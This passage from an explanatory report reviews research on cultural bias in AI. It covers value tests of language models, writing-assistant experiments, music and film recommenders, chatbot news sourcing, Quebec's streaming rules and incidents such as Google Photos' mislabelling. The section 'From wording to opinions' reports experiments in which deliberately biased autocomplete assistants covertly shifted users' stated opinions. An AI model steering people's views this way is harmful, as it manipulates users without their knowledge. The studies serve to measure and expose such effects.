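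| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

These figures hardly support the conclusion. GPT-3.5 and Qwen score almost the same under the Universal Declaration, although they differ greatly in how Western they are. BLOOM, the least Western model, has fewer violations than GPT-3.5, the most Western, under all three regional documents. The apparent link depends heavily on GPT-4, which did best throughout and was also one of the judges.

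Some of the answers counted as violations are factual claims, not opinions. GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, even though saying that it happens does not violate anyone's rights. The clearer cases do not divide neatly by culture. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is.

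The moral objection holds even though the statistics are weak, because the example of Tajikistan doesn't depend on them. But it applies to only some questions. No human rights charter requires people to care little about God or to be only moderately proud of their country, and a model could vary its answers on those subjects without endorsing violence or discrimination. Other questions are harder to classify. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and disagreed about, among other things, whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference.

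How closely a model should match national opinion also depends on whether the user wants a description or advice. Someone who asks what most people in Taiwan think about abortion needs an accurate answer, whatever the model's developers believe, so GPT-4o's poor imitation of Taiwanese views is a fault. But marriage advice based on the national average would badly serve a Jordanian who disagrees with most Jordanians.

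Zhou and colleagues suggest Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, as a partial remedy. Tunguz reports that Anthropic already draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in training Claude. When a developer chooses principles like these, some of the model's closeness to Western answers is deliberate, so critics have to challenge the principles as well as the data.

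## Experiments with people who write with AI

A model's bias towards American answers would matter less if people corrected it before using the model's words. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether people do this by asking 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

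The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and each had lived in India or the United States since birth. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o while they wrote. When a writer paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not asked it for American suggestions. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian.

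| Average per essay | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |
| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Both groups ignored most of the suggestions, yet GPT-4o supplied about half of the average Indian essay.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency from the tool, but both groups saved roughly a third of their time, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. They base this conclusion on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. That measure is lower for anyone who types slowly or accepts many suggestions, whether or not the suggestions saved time.

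They also report that Indians modified suggestions in more of their essays than Americans did (63.5 per cent against 59.4), which would mean the suggestions suited them less. But their significance test treats 100 random resamplings of the same essays as 100 new observations. With only 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

### Diwali with and without suggestions

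One Indian participant who wrote without AI described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as four days of firecrackers and sweets, with earthen lamps and the worship of cows and the goddess Laxmi. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". In essays on biryani, a rice dish, a participant writing without AI mentioned the Malabar style of cooking, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one writing with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

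The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote the two texts in each pair. The contrast is also less complete than they describe. They write that the essays written with AI lacked details such as firecrackers, but the one they print mentions fireworks.

To compare the essays, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, known as an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. This score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.48 when neither writer had AI and 0.54 when both did. Essays within each country were also more alike when the writers had AI.

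The rise is probably real, but the significance tests make it look more certain than it is. The 2,784 comparisons between unaided essays come from only 53 people, and each essay appears in many comparisons.

In a further test, a simple program guessed each writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6 per cent of the unaided essays and 83.5 per cent of those written with AI. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

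### More alike, or more American?

Writing can become less varied or move towards one culture, and either change can happen without the other. Suppose people in Lagos and Ohio would have described a dozen different breakfasts, but an assistant leads them all to write about porridge. Variety falls in both places, but the essays from Lagos are no more American than before. Now suppose everyone in Lagos would have written about akara, and the assistant leads half of them to write about pancakes instead. The essays from Lagos become both more American and more varied.

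Cosine similarity measures only how close two texts are, so it can't show which of them moved. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indian and American essays when only one country's writers had AI. Similarity was 0.22 standard deviations higher when only the Indian writer in a pair had AI than when neither writer did, and 0.12 higher when only the American had it. They take this as a sign that AI moves Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse.

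This is weak evidence because both effects are small and the researchers report no test of the difference between them. The Indian participants also accepted more of GPT-4o's text, so they would have moved further even if the tool drew everyone towards the same bland style, somewhere between the two countries' habits.

The email results also suggest a shift towards bland writing. The program's accuracy fell most on the emails, although the researchers describe the AI's suggestions for that task as generic and not noticeably Western. "Finds you well" was among the most common suggestions.

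Word choice gives better evidence that the change went in one direction. The researchers divided the number of different words in each essay by its total number of words. Without AI, Indians scored lower than Americans, meaning they repeated words more often. With AI, the Americans' score stayed the same and the Indians' rose to match it, so by this measure Indian writing became both more American and more varied.

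There were too few essays to show a change in what people chose to write about, which would be the clearest evidence. None of the Indians writing without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 writing with AI did. Almost the same share chose Christmas as their favourite festival without AI (3 out of 24) as with it (5 out of 36).

Writers on the subject often claim both that language models make expression more uniform and that they pull it towards dominant norms. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, opinions and reasoning. They argue that models favour common phrasing because they learn to predict the next piece of text, and that this draws users towards the norms of well-off, English-speaking people in rich countries. However, the narrowing comes largely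 from how developers post-train models and sample from them. Much of the evidence for a pull towards those norms concerns text that models wrote alone, such as a finding cited in the review that AI-written college application essays resemble those of affluent applicants.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change, before and after post-training, and sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which became more or less common. A model specialised in climate questions helped to preserve a broader range. The same kind of count could show whether Indian festivals become less common relative to American ones or whether all festivals lose their details. But the study tested only models, so its results don't show what people would write after reading the answers.

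Sameness is also not always a loss. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, point out that a model should give everyone the same answer to a factual question, but not give the same riddle to everyone who asks for one. A boss reading a request for leave mainly needs the dates and may not miss the writer's personal style, but an essay about Diwali is valuable mostly for its details.

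### Later experiments in India, America and Japan

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the same writing tasks for 149 new participants, again using GPT-4o. Indians again relied on it more, taking 44 per cent of their text from it, compared with 18 per cent for Americans. The experiment did not repeat the earlier finding about style, because every participant had suggestions and there was no group without them for comparison.

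One experiment tried to reduce people's reliance on AI when writing essays. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values. The AI's share of their essays was 24 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. When participants first answered the questions themselves, the drop in reliance was smaller and not statistically clear, and their essays were more alike than those of people who saw no chart. The experiment had no group that saw a neutral notice about AI, so the chart may have worked simply by making people pause.

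*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and let people write in their own languages. The 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor, the first without AI. For the other two, they could start from a complete AI draft, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. In a request for leave to attend a friend's wedding, the direct draft said that missing it "is truly not an option for me", while the indirect draft included an apology for "this selfish request".

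The researchers counted expressions such as apologies and polite request forms. Unaided Japanese emails contained more of them than American ones. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed from each person's unaided email.

| | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

An apologetic draft made Americans apologise, so Western suggestions are not the only ones that influence writers. Sakai and colleagues add that drafts shift people more when they clash with the writer's culture, but that follows almost automatically from how little people edited. On average, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. Someone who submits a draft nearly unchanged ends up with its style, so the more their own style differed from the draft's, the larger the shift. Japanese participants actually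 kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one.

The size of these shifts is a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers deliberately chose the most contrasting drafts from those written by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their trials, Japanese prompts produced more indirect drafts than English prompts, with 10.5 indirect expressions per 100 words against 7.8. A Japanese employee who asks in Japanese would therefore probably get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment. The analysis also covers only people who asked for a draft both times. 97 per cent of the Japanese participants did so, compared with 64 per cent of the Americans.

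### From wording to opinions

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant deliberately biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion, which suggests they were not just accepting its phrases to save time.

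A larger study of 2,582 people found the same kind of shift in two experiments, according to its abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in schools among the topics. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks before the second experiment, and that the opinions of those who wrote without AI did not shift. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced its effect.

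These experiments show that suggestions designed to argue for one side can change a writer's stated opinion. Ordinary suggestions may contain much less opinion for writers to absorb. When Gao and colleagues compared the suggestions in their study with GPT-4o's answers about values, most of the suggestions were neutral. To connect this research with the experiments on cultural style, researchers would have to give Indian writers unaltered suggestions and measure their values before and after.

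People may also let an AI's wording of their opinions stand. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers then asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in small ways. This does not necessarily show carelessness, since some paragraphs may have needed no changes.

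### Does the change last?

Agarwal and colleagues paid each person $2 for four essays of at least 50 words. A fixed fee rewards finishing quickly, and someone paid to describe Diwali to a stranger has less reason to be accurate than someone writing to a cousin. The participants in Sakai and colleagues' study never sent the emails they wrote. But the Indians on Prolific may know American culture better than most Indians, which could have made the westward shift look smaller.

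None of the experiments on cultural style followed people after the session, so they don't show whether any effect on their writing lasts. A Japanese employee who submits a blunt draft written with AI may still write as politely as before without it. Testing this would require samples of people's unaided writing from before and after months of using an assistant, along with a comparison group that didn't use one.

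Public posts cover a longer period, but they are easy to misread. An earlier study by Liu of two American political forums on Reddit found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined that study in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. The model it used scores longer texts as more similar, whatever they say. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so their similarity score fell and then levelled off, which looked like the start of a new trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 per cent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

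This problem probably does not undermine Agarwal and colleagues' result. Their essays were similar in length, and Liu and Shu did not rate any one-time comparison as at risk if it used embeddings from a commercial provider. Liu and Shu also re-analysed a well-known experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without an idea from an AI. They still found that stories written with one AI idea were more alike than those written without one.

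After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no sudden rise in similarity within either political group after ChatGPT appeared. The two groups had become more like each other between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu don't know how many of the commenters used AI, and American political forums are weak evidence of whether Indian or Japanese writing is changing.

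## Recommendation systems and personalised media

Streaming services and social media hold far more than anyone could look through, so a recommender system chooses much of what people see first. It learns from records of behaviour, such as plays, clicks and ratings. The people who use a service most, and the countries with the most customers, therefore have the most influence on what the system learns.

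### What a play tells the software

The usual method, collaborative filtering, finds people with overlapping histories and suggests to each what the others have played. An older version, ItemKNN, scores how similar two songs are by dividing the number of people who played both by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. Two songs with 500 listeners each, 50 of them shared, score 50 / √(500 × 500) = 0.1. The program then suggests the songs most similar to those a user already plays.

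The score is much less reliable for a song with a small audience. If a local song has five listeners and one of them also plays a hit with 500 listeners, the similarity is 0.02. If a second listener happens to play the hit, the similarity doubles to 0.04. For the two larger songs, one more shared listener raises the score only from 0.1 to 0.102. A small catalogue adds to the problem, because the program has few other local songs to suggest to someone who likes one.

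NeuMF, a newer system, gives every user and every song a list of numbers and trains a neural network to predict from the two lists whether the user will play the song. A song with few plays provides little data for this training, just as a few pages about akara provide little data for training a language model.

A missing play also doesn't show whether the listener dislikes the song or has never come across it. When the company retrains the system on recent plays, the system's earlier suggestions have partly determined which songs have any plays to learn from.

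### From 20 per cent to 10 in five rounds

Suppose local music has 20 per cent of listening in some country, half of all listening follows recommendations, and the system recommends local music at three quarters of its current share. In the first round, the half that people choose for themselves is 20 per cent local and the recommended half is 15 per cent local, so the overall share falls to 17.5 per cent. If the system learns from the new share, and people's own choices drift along with it, every round multiplies the share by

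0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

After five rounds, local music has about 10 per cent of listening. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| What changes in the example | Local share after five rounds (%) | Long run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 0 |
| Only a tenth of listening follows recommendations | 17.6 | 0 |
| People's own choices stay 20 per cent local | 16.0 | 16.0 |
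| The system recommends local music at its current share | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| The system recommends it at 1.25 times its current share | 36.0 | Keeps rising |

If listeners have firm tastes, local music's share stops falling at 16 per cent. Correcting the ranking also stops the decline, but if the correction comes after five rounds and only matches the current share, local music stays at 10 per cent unless listeners' own choices raise it.

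Many listeners probably choose less than half of their music through recommendations. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which only a minority of streaming users relied mainly on recommendations to choose their music.

### Last.fm and Deezer give different answers

In 2022 Oleg Lesota and colleagues tested whether recommendation algorithms suggest less local music than people play. They used 14 million plays logged by about 13,000 users in 20 countries on Last.fm, a website where people record their listening. Users in every country played a lot of American music, though its share varied widely. One algorithm, NeuMF, recommended less local music than users played, while another, ItemKNN, recommended more in most countries.

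Matrosova and colleagues repeated the test with records from the streaming service Deezer, where three of the six researchers worked. They took 10,000 users each from France, Germany and Brazil, who had played about 4 million tracks in March 2019. Their measure of bias is the local share of a user's recommendations minus the local share of that user's listening, averaged over users. For example, a user scores −0.1 if 40 per cent of their plays are local but only three of their ten recommended songs are.

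Both algorithms now favoured local music on average in all three countries, with the same settings and the same source of country labels as the 2022 study. One likely reason is that Last.fm and Deezer have different audiences. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts, many of them English speakers. Its French users' favourites included Portishead and Radiohead, while Deezer's French users mostly played recent French rap and pop. Among Brazilian users, the share of listening that went to local music was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. A recommender trained on Last.fm learns the habits of people who prefer foreign music, and researchers who test it there test it on the same unrepresentative group.

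The direction of the bias could also change with the training data, the length of the recommendation list and the training run. On the Last.fm data, NeuMF switched to recommending too much local music in Germany when the researchers trained it on German users alone, and ItemKNN switched to recommending too little in Brazil when they trained it on Brazilian users alone. In one case, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 songs and too much in lists of 50 or more. In France, some training runs of the same model recommended too much local music and others too little.

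The share of local music in people's listening is uncertain because it depends on which country each artist is assigned to. Deezer records both an artist's country of origin and the country where the artist is mainly active, and MusicBrainz, a volunteer-run music encyclopedia, has its own country labels.

| Deezer users in | Local share, by country of activity (%) | By country of origin (%) | By MusicBrainz (%) | Plays with a label (%) |
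|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50 | 34 | 38 | 75–76 |
| Germany | 40 | 30 | 33 | 60–69 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 38 | 36–41 |

The shares of local music count only plays with a country label, so they leave out most Brazilian listening. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when music was classified by country of activity, but towards it when classified by country of origin. The most stable finding was that Brazil had the strongest bias towards local music under nearly all settings, perhaps because many Brazilian users play almost nothing else.

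### A hundred rounds with simulated listeners

These tests measure a single set of recommendations. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when a system keeps learning from its own suggestions. The researchers trained a recommender on data covering about 12,000 Last.fm users and 100,000 tracks, then had it offer each user ten new tracks. Each simulated user "played" one of the ten, with a probability of about 15 per cent for the first and about 6 per cent for the last. The researchers added these plays to the data, retrained the model and repeated the process 100 times.

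The table compares the recommendations in the last round with users' original listening, in which 18 per cent of the music was local. The accuracy score shows how highly the model ranked tracks that the researchers had hidden from it at the start. The best possible score is 1.

| Algorithm | Change in local share | Change in US share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.03 |
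| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.12 |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.13 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.14 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.26 |

The changes are relative, so NeuMF's local share ended at about 11 per cent. NeuMF was already recommending too little local music in the first round, so the feedback loop did not cause all of that drop. The gap then widened for NeuMF and MultiVAE, while BPR and ItemKNN seemed to return towards the original level.

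The more accurate the algorithm, the more local music it kept. Six algorithms are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers used default settings that may not have suited NeuMF. But the pattern makes sense, because a program with little information about a user can do no better than suggest what is popular with everyone, which is mostly foreign music. If the pattern holds, companies would have a commercial reason to fix much of the problem.

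The average share of local music can stay the same while individual users' shares change considerably. ItemKNN kept the overall local share almost constant but changed the mix of countries in people's listening more than any other algorithm except the popularity list. This could happen if one user's local share fell from 20 to 10 per cent while another's rose from 20 to 30.

Apart from NeuMF and the popularity list, the algorithms raised the American share significantly in only a few countries, and music from third countries replaced much of the lost local music. The mix changed most for listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy. Norway and the Netherlands also had few tracks in the data, but the mix changed less there, possibly because listeners already played more American and less domestic music. A recommender can look well calibrated in a country simply because its listeners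 were already close to the American norm.

The simulated listeners never search for a song, skip one or cancel a subscription, and everything they add to their histories comes from the recommender. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how far any algorithm would change a real country's listening, but it is still good evidence that algorithms differ.

### Feeds, test accounts and a rule about wrinkles

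Video and social feeds are harder to study because researchers rarely have the company's records. They can open test accounts that differ in one respect, such as location or the first few videos watched, and compare what each account receives. This gives good control, but scripted accounts don't behave like people. Researchers can also ask people to download and donate their viewing histories. These show real use, but the volunteers may be unrepresentative, and the histories seldom include what the feed could have shown instead.

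Test accounts can show a pattern in recommendations but may not show its cause. In February 2020 the AI researcher Marc Faddoul opened a new TikTok account and reported that when he followed one person, the app suggested others of similar race and appearance. TikTok answered that its suggestions depended on which accounts people follow together. Both claims could be true, because if followers tend to choose people who look alike, collaborative filtering will reproduce that preference without analysing faces.

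Sometimes a written rule causes the bias. In March 2020 The Intercept published internal TikTok guidelines that told moderators to keep videos out of the main feed if they showed people with wrinkles, a beer belly or "ugly facial looks", or if they were filmed in slums or shabby homes. The stated reason was that such videos would put off new users. TikTok said that most of the rules were no longer in use or had never applied, and that they had been an early attempt to prevent bullying.

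Documents like these prove that the rule existed, but not how often moderators followed it. Adding videos from poor homes to the training data would not have helped while such a rule was in force. Removing the rule might not be enough either, because a recommender trained on clicks from that period would have learned from a feed without those videos.

### Asking a chatbot for a singer or a film

People also ask language models what to listen to or watch. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral for the "Top 100" singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then for their countries. Americans dominated most of the lists, and musicians from Asia and Africa were almost absent. The composers were more often European but still included a surprising number of Americans. Asking in Chinese or Spanish made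 little difference.

Kruspe acknowledges that someone who asks for a top 100 may well want internationally famous names. A second experiment avoids this problem by asking the models to rate each country's music on qualities such as complexity and creativity. Western countries again scored highest on almost everything, although India did well on "tradition". There is no correct rating for the complexity of a whole country's music, so these scores are hard to defend as a fair report of what is popular.

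*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested film recommendations from Google's Gemma 3 for users with no viewing history. Western films made up 91.3 per cent of the recommendations when the user was not described, 48.0 per cent when the user was "a Chinese" and 22.0 per cent when the user was "a Japanese". The model can therefore recommend many non-Western films, but it defaults to Western ones when it has no description of the user. The lower share for Japanese users is also a problem, because a Japanese user who wants a Hollywood thriller may have to ask for one.

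These chatbot recommendations could also influence the data that later language models and recommenders learn from, if people publish the lists on the web or play the recommended songs and films. None of these three tests measured whether people follow the recommendations.

### Latin American news from foreign newspapers

A chatbot that searches the web before answering also chooses sources, and its choice can favour some countries' outlets. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of the test-account method. The study sent queries about 1,901 events in nine countries to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok). It varied the user's language and location to imitate a local, a tourist, an emigrant or a foreigner.

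For local users, 41.3 per cent of the news that search engines returned came from domestic outlets. The share for language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, and the models also drew on a less diverse set of outlets. For other kinds of user, neither search engines nor language models consistently returned a higher share of domestic news.

All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about them from it. The skew must come from what the search tools returned and how the models selected from those results, though training may have affected the selection. Most of the skew was already present in ordinary search. Some foreign coverage is also to be expected, because 771 of the events involved more than one country and foreign reporting can be useful where the local press is weak or partisan.

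English-language sources appear to gain in particular. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) finds that outlets publishing in English make up 26.8 per cent of news sites and 40.1 per cent of traffic but 61.9 per cent of AI systems' citations. However, the answers came mainly from English queries, which naturally lead to English sources.

Questions about news in other languages are a better test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) followed six chatbots for 14 days. For Russian queries, the English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4 per cent of the citations, while rbc.ru, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2 per cent. These figures compare two English sites with one Russian site and leave out most of the citations, so they don't show that English sources were in the majority. One of the six chatbots, Claude 4.5 Sonnet,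 cited no Guardian articles in four of the regions and often used the Hindi news site Aaj Tak. The chatbots were answering questions about the same news, so developers evidently have some control over which sources their systems use.

### Why Quebec plays so little French music

A country's low share of local listening could come from the algorithm, but also from a thin catalogue, weak marketing or people's tastes. Quebec is a useful case because most people there speak French, yet very little of the music is in French. *Écoute musicale en ligne* (Cyr, 2026) summarises a comparison of Quebec with the rest of Canada and 24 European countries, which the province's French language commissioner, Benoît Dubreuil, published in October 2026.

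| | Listening to artists who sing in a national language (%) | The same share among the ten most-played artists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 12 | 2 |
| Denmark | 25 | 66 |
| Czechia | 25 | 76 |
| Finland | 34 | 74 |

According to Noovo Info's *Les Québécois se distinguent par leur manque d'intérêt envers les artistes nationaux* (2026), no Canadian who sings in French was among Quebec's ten most-played artists in 2022, 2024 or 2025.

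The commissioner concludes that algorithms do not seem to be the origin of the problem. The comparison with Finland supports this, since streaming services use recommenders there too, yet the national languages have nearly three times the share. A small market can't be the whole explanation either, because Quebec has about 9 million people and Finland fewer than 6 million. The commissioner points to widespread knowledge of English, habits inherited from earlier generations, weak links with other French-speaking countries, and a tendency to see French-language music as a statement of identity rather than something for everyone.

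Supply and marketing matter too. French accounts for only 22 per cent of rap listening in Quebec, while national languages account for 40 to 60 per cent in most of the other places studied. Quebec is also the only market studied where the national language does no better among new releases than among older songs. That suggests a problem with the music Quebec produces or how it is promoted, although a recommender that learned from old plays could also hold new French songs back. The commissioner thinks algorithms may help keep French music in a niche by favouring songs that are already popular and closely linked to each other.

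Comparing countries cannot measure how much each cause contributes, because habits formed by past recommendations look like taste. A streaming service could get a much better estimate by giving a random group of users a different ranking for several months, then comparing what they and other users search for on their own. The Deezer records could not show this because they mixed songs that people had chosen with songs the service had recommended.

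### Quotas and discoverability rules

Governments have responded with quotas, which reserve a minimum share of a catalogue for certain works, and discoverability rules, which require a service to make certain works easy to find. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. The directive does not cover music streaming.

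Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 says that streaming services should ensure people can find Canadian programmes, including French ones, but the details are still to come. In *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*, Karadeglija (2026) reported in August that the broadcast regulator, the CRTC, would press on with rules on availability and visibility but had not yet set dates for its proceedings. The plans had helped end trade talks with the United States. In November, a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple objected to Canada's discoverability rules, as Collins (2026) reported in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*.

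Quebec adopted its own law, Bill 109, in December 2025. It lets the government regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language works, and it requires services to offer an interface in French. It was still not in force in late August 2026 because the government had not yet created an oversight office or written the regulations (Geist, 2026). In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, Michael Geist, a law professor and critic of the bill, argues that it is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and he expects the federal government to support a legal challenge. During the Quebec election campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed 30 per cent French-language content on large platforms, according to *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* (Plante, 2026).

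Geist also warns that services would meet a quota by cutting English programmes. A service with 1,000 titles, 100 of them French, can reach 30 per cent by adding 286 French titles or by removing 667 titles in other languages. Removing titles would avoid the cost of new licences but give viewers no more French programmes. Even 286 additional French titles would do little if the recommender never showed them, so a catalogue quota does not by itself affect the feedback loop. A discoverability rule could affect it, but a service might comply with a row of French titles that most people scroll past.

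There is little evidence that such rules change what people play. Matrosova and colleagues mention research on radio, where the American share of the charts rose quickly from the 1960s and more slowly from the 1990s. The researchers attribute the slowdown partly to quotas for local music in countries such as France, but also to cheaper production on CD and MTV's local channels, so their work does not isolate the effect of the quotas.

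Listening can also change without a new rule. Spotify said in December 2026 that plays of French-language music in Quebec had risen 11 per cent in a year, faster than listening overall, as reported in Noovo Info's *La musique francophone en hausse dans les écoutes de Spotify* (2026). Bill 109 is unlikely to explain this, because it was not in force for most of that year. The rise is also modest, since if French started at the commissioner's figure of 12 per cent and total listening did not fall, its share of listening rose to at most 13.3 per cent.

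Any rule must also define what it is meant to promote. Drake, the most-played artist in Canada in 2026, is Canadian but raps in English. The Belgian singer Angèle sings in French, so promoting her could help a service meet a language target without helping any Quebec musicians. In October 2026 the CRTC (2026) launched a free database for identifying Canadian music, which should make a nationality rule easier to apply, but a language rule would need separate language labels.

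## Reported failures in products people use

Some failures become public before researchers look for them, because a user posts a screenshot or the police arrest the wrong man. A single report proves that a failure can happen and often shows how it harmed someone, but it rarely reveals the cause.

### Gorillas in Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released an app that automatically labelled people's photographs. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, under the heading "Gorillas". About two hours after he complained on Twitter, a senior Google engineer asked permission to examine his account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

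Google's lasting remedy was to block the word "gorilla". A spokesperson confirmed this to Wired, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, and said the company also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The block was apparently still in place eight years after the incident, when The New York Times tested the app on 44 images for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the primates.

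A shortage of Black faces in the training data is a plausible cause, and it would fit the results of *Gender Shades*, where commercial programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. But Google's remedy doesn't show whether this was the cause, because blocking a word hides the label whatever the model has learned. If Google had added photographs and the error had disappeared, that would have supported the data explanation. Blocking the word also stops outsiders from checking whether newer versions still make the mistake.

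The block may still have been a sensible choice. Even if retraining had cut the error to one in a hundred million photographs, an app that sorts ten billion would still insult about a hundred people, and few users need to search for gorillas. Facebook made a similar choice in 2021, after its software offered more "videos about primates" to people watching a video of Black men. The company apologised and disabled the feature, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

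### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture from a building site on Facebook with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. These details come from the newspaper Haaretz, as summarised in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*. The police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

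Nobody outside Facebook knows why the software made this mistake. Arabic speakers told Haaretz that Facebook's "English transliteration" of the greeting looked like the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this explanation puzzling, and it isn't obvious why a program translating Arabic into Hebrew would need Latin letters. The translation data may have contained too few informal Palestinian greetings, but that is a guess.

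No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, so the police treated a rough translation as evidence of a crime. Suresh and Guttag would call this deployment bias. Better data would make such mistranslations rarer, but having one Arabic speaker read the post would probably have prevented the arrest.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts during a conflict

Meta, Facebook's owner, let outsiders examine a later failure much more closely. During the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021, its moderation appeared to treat the two sides differently. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights, to investigate. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, and analysed how human reviewers and software had enforced Meta's rules in Arabic and Hebrew.

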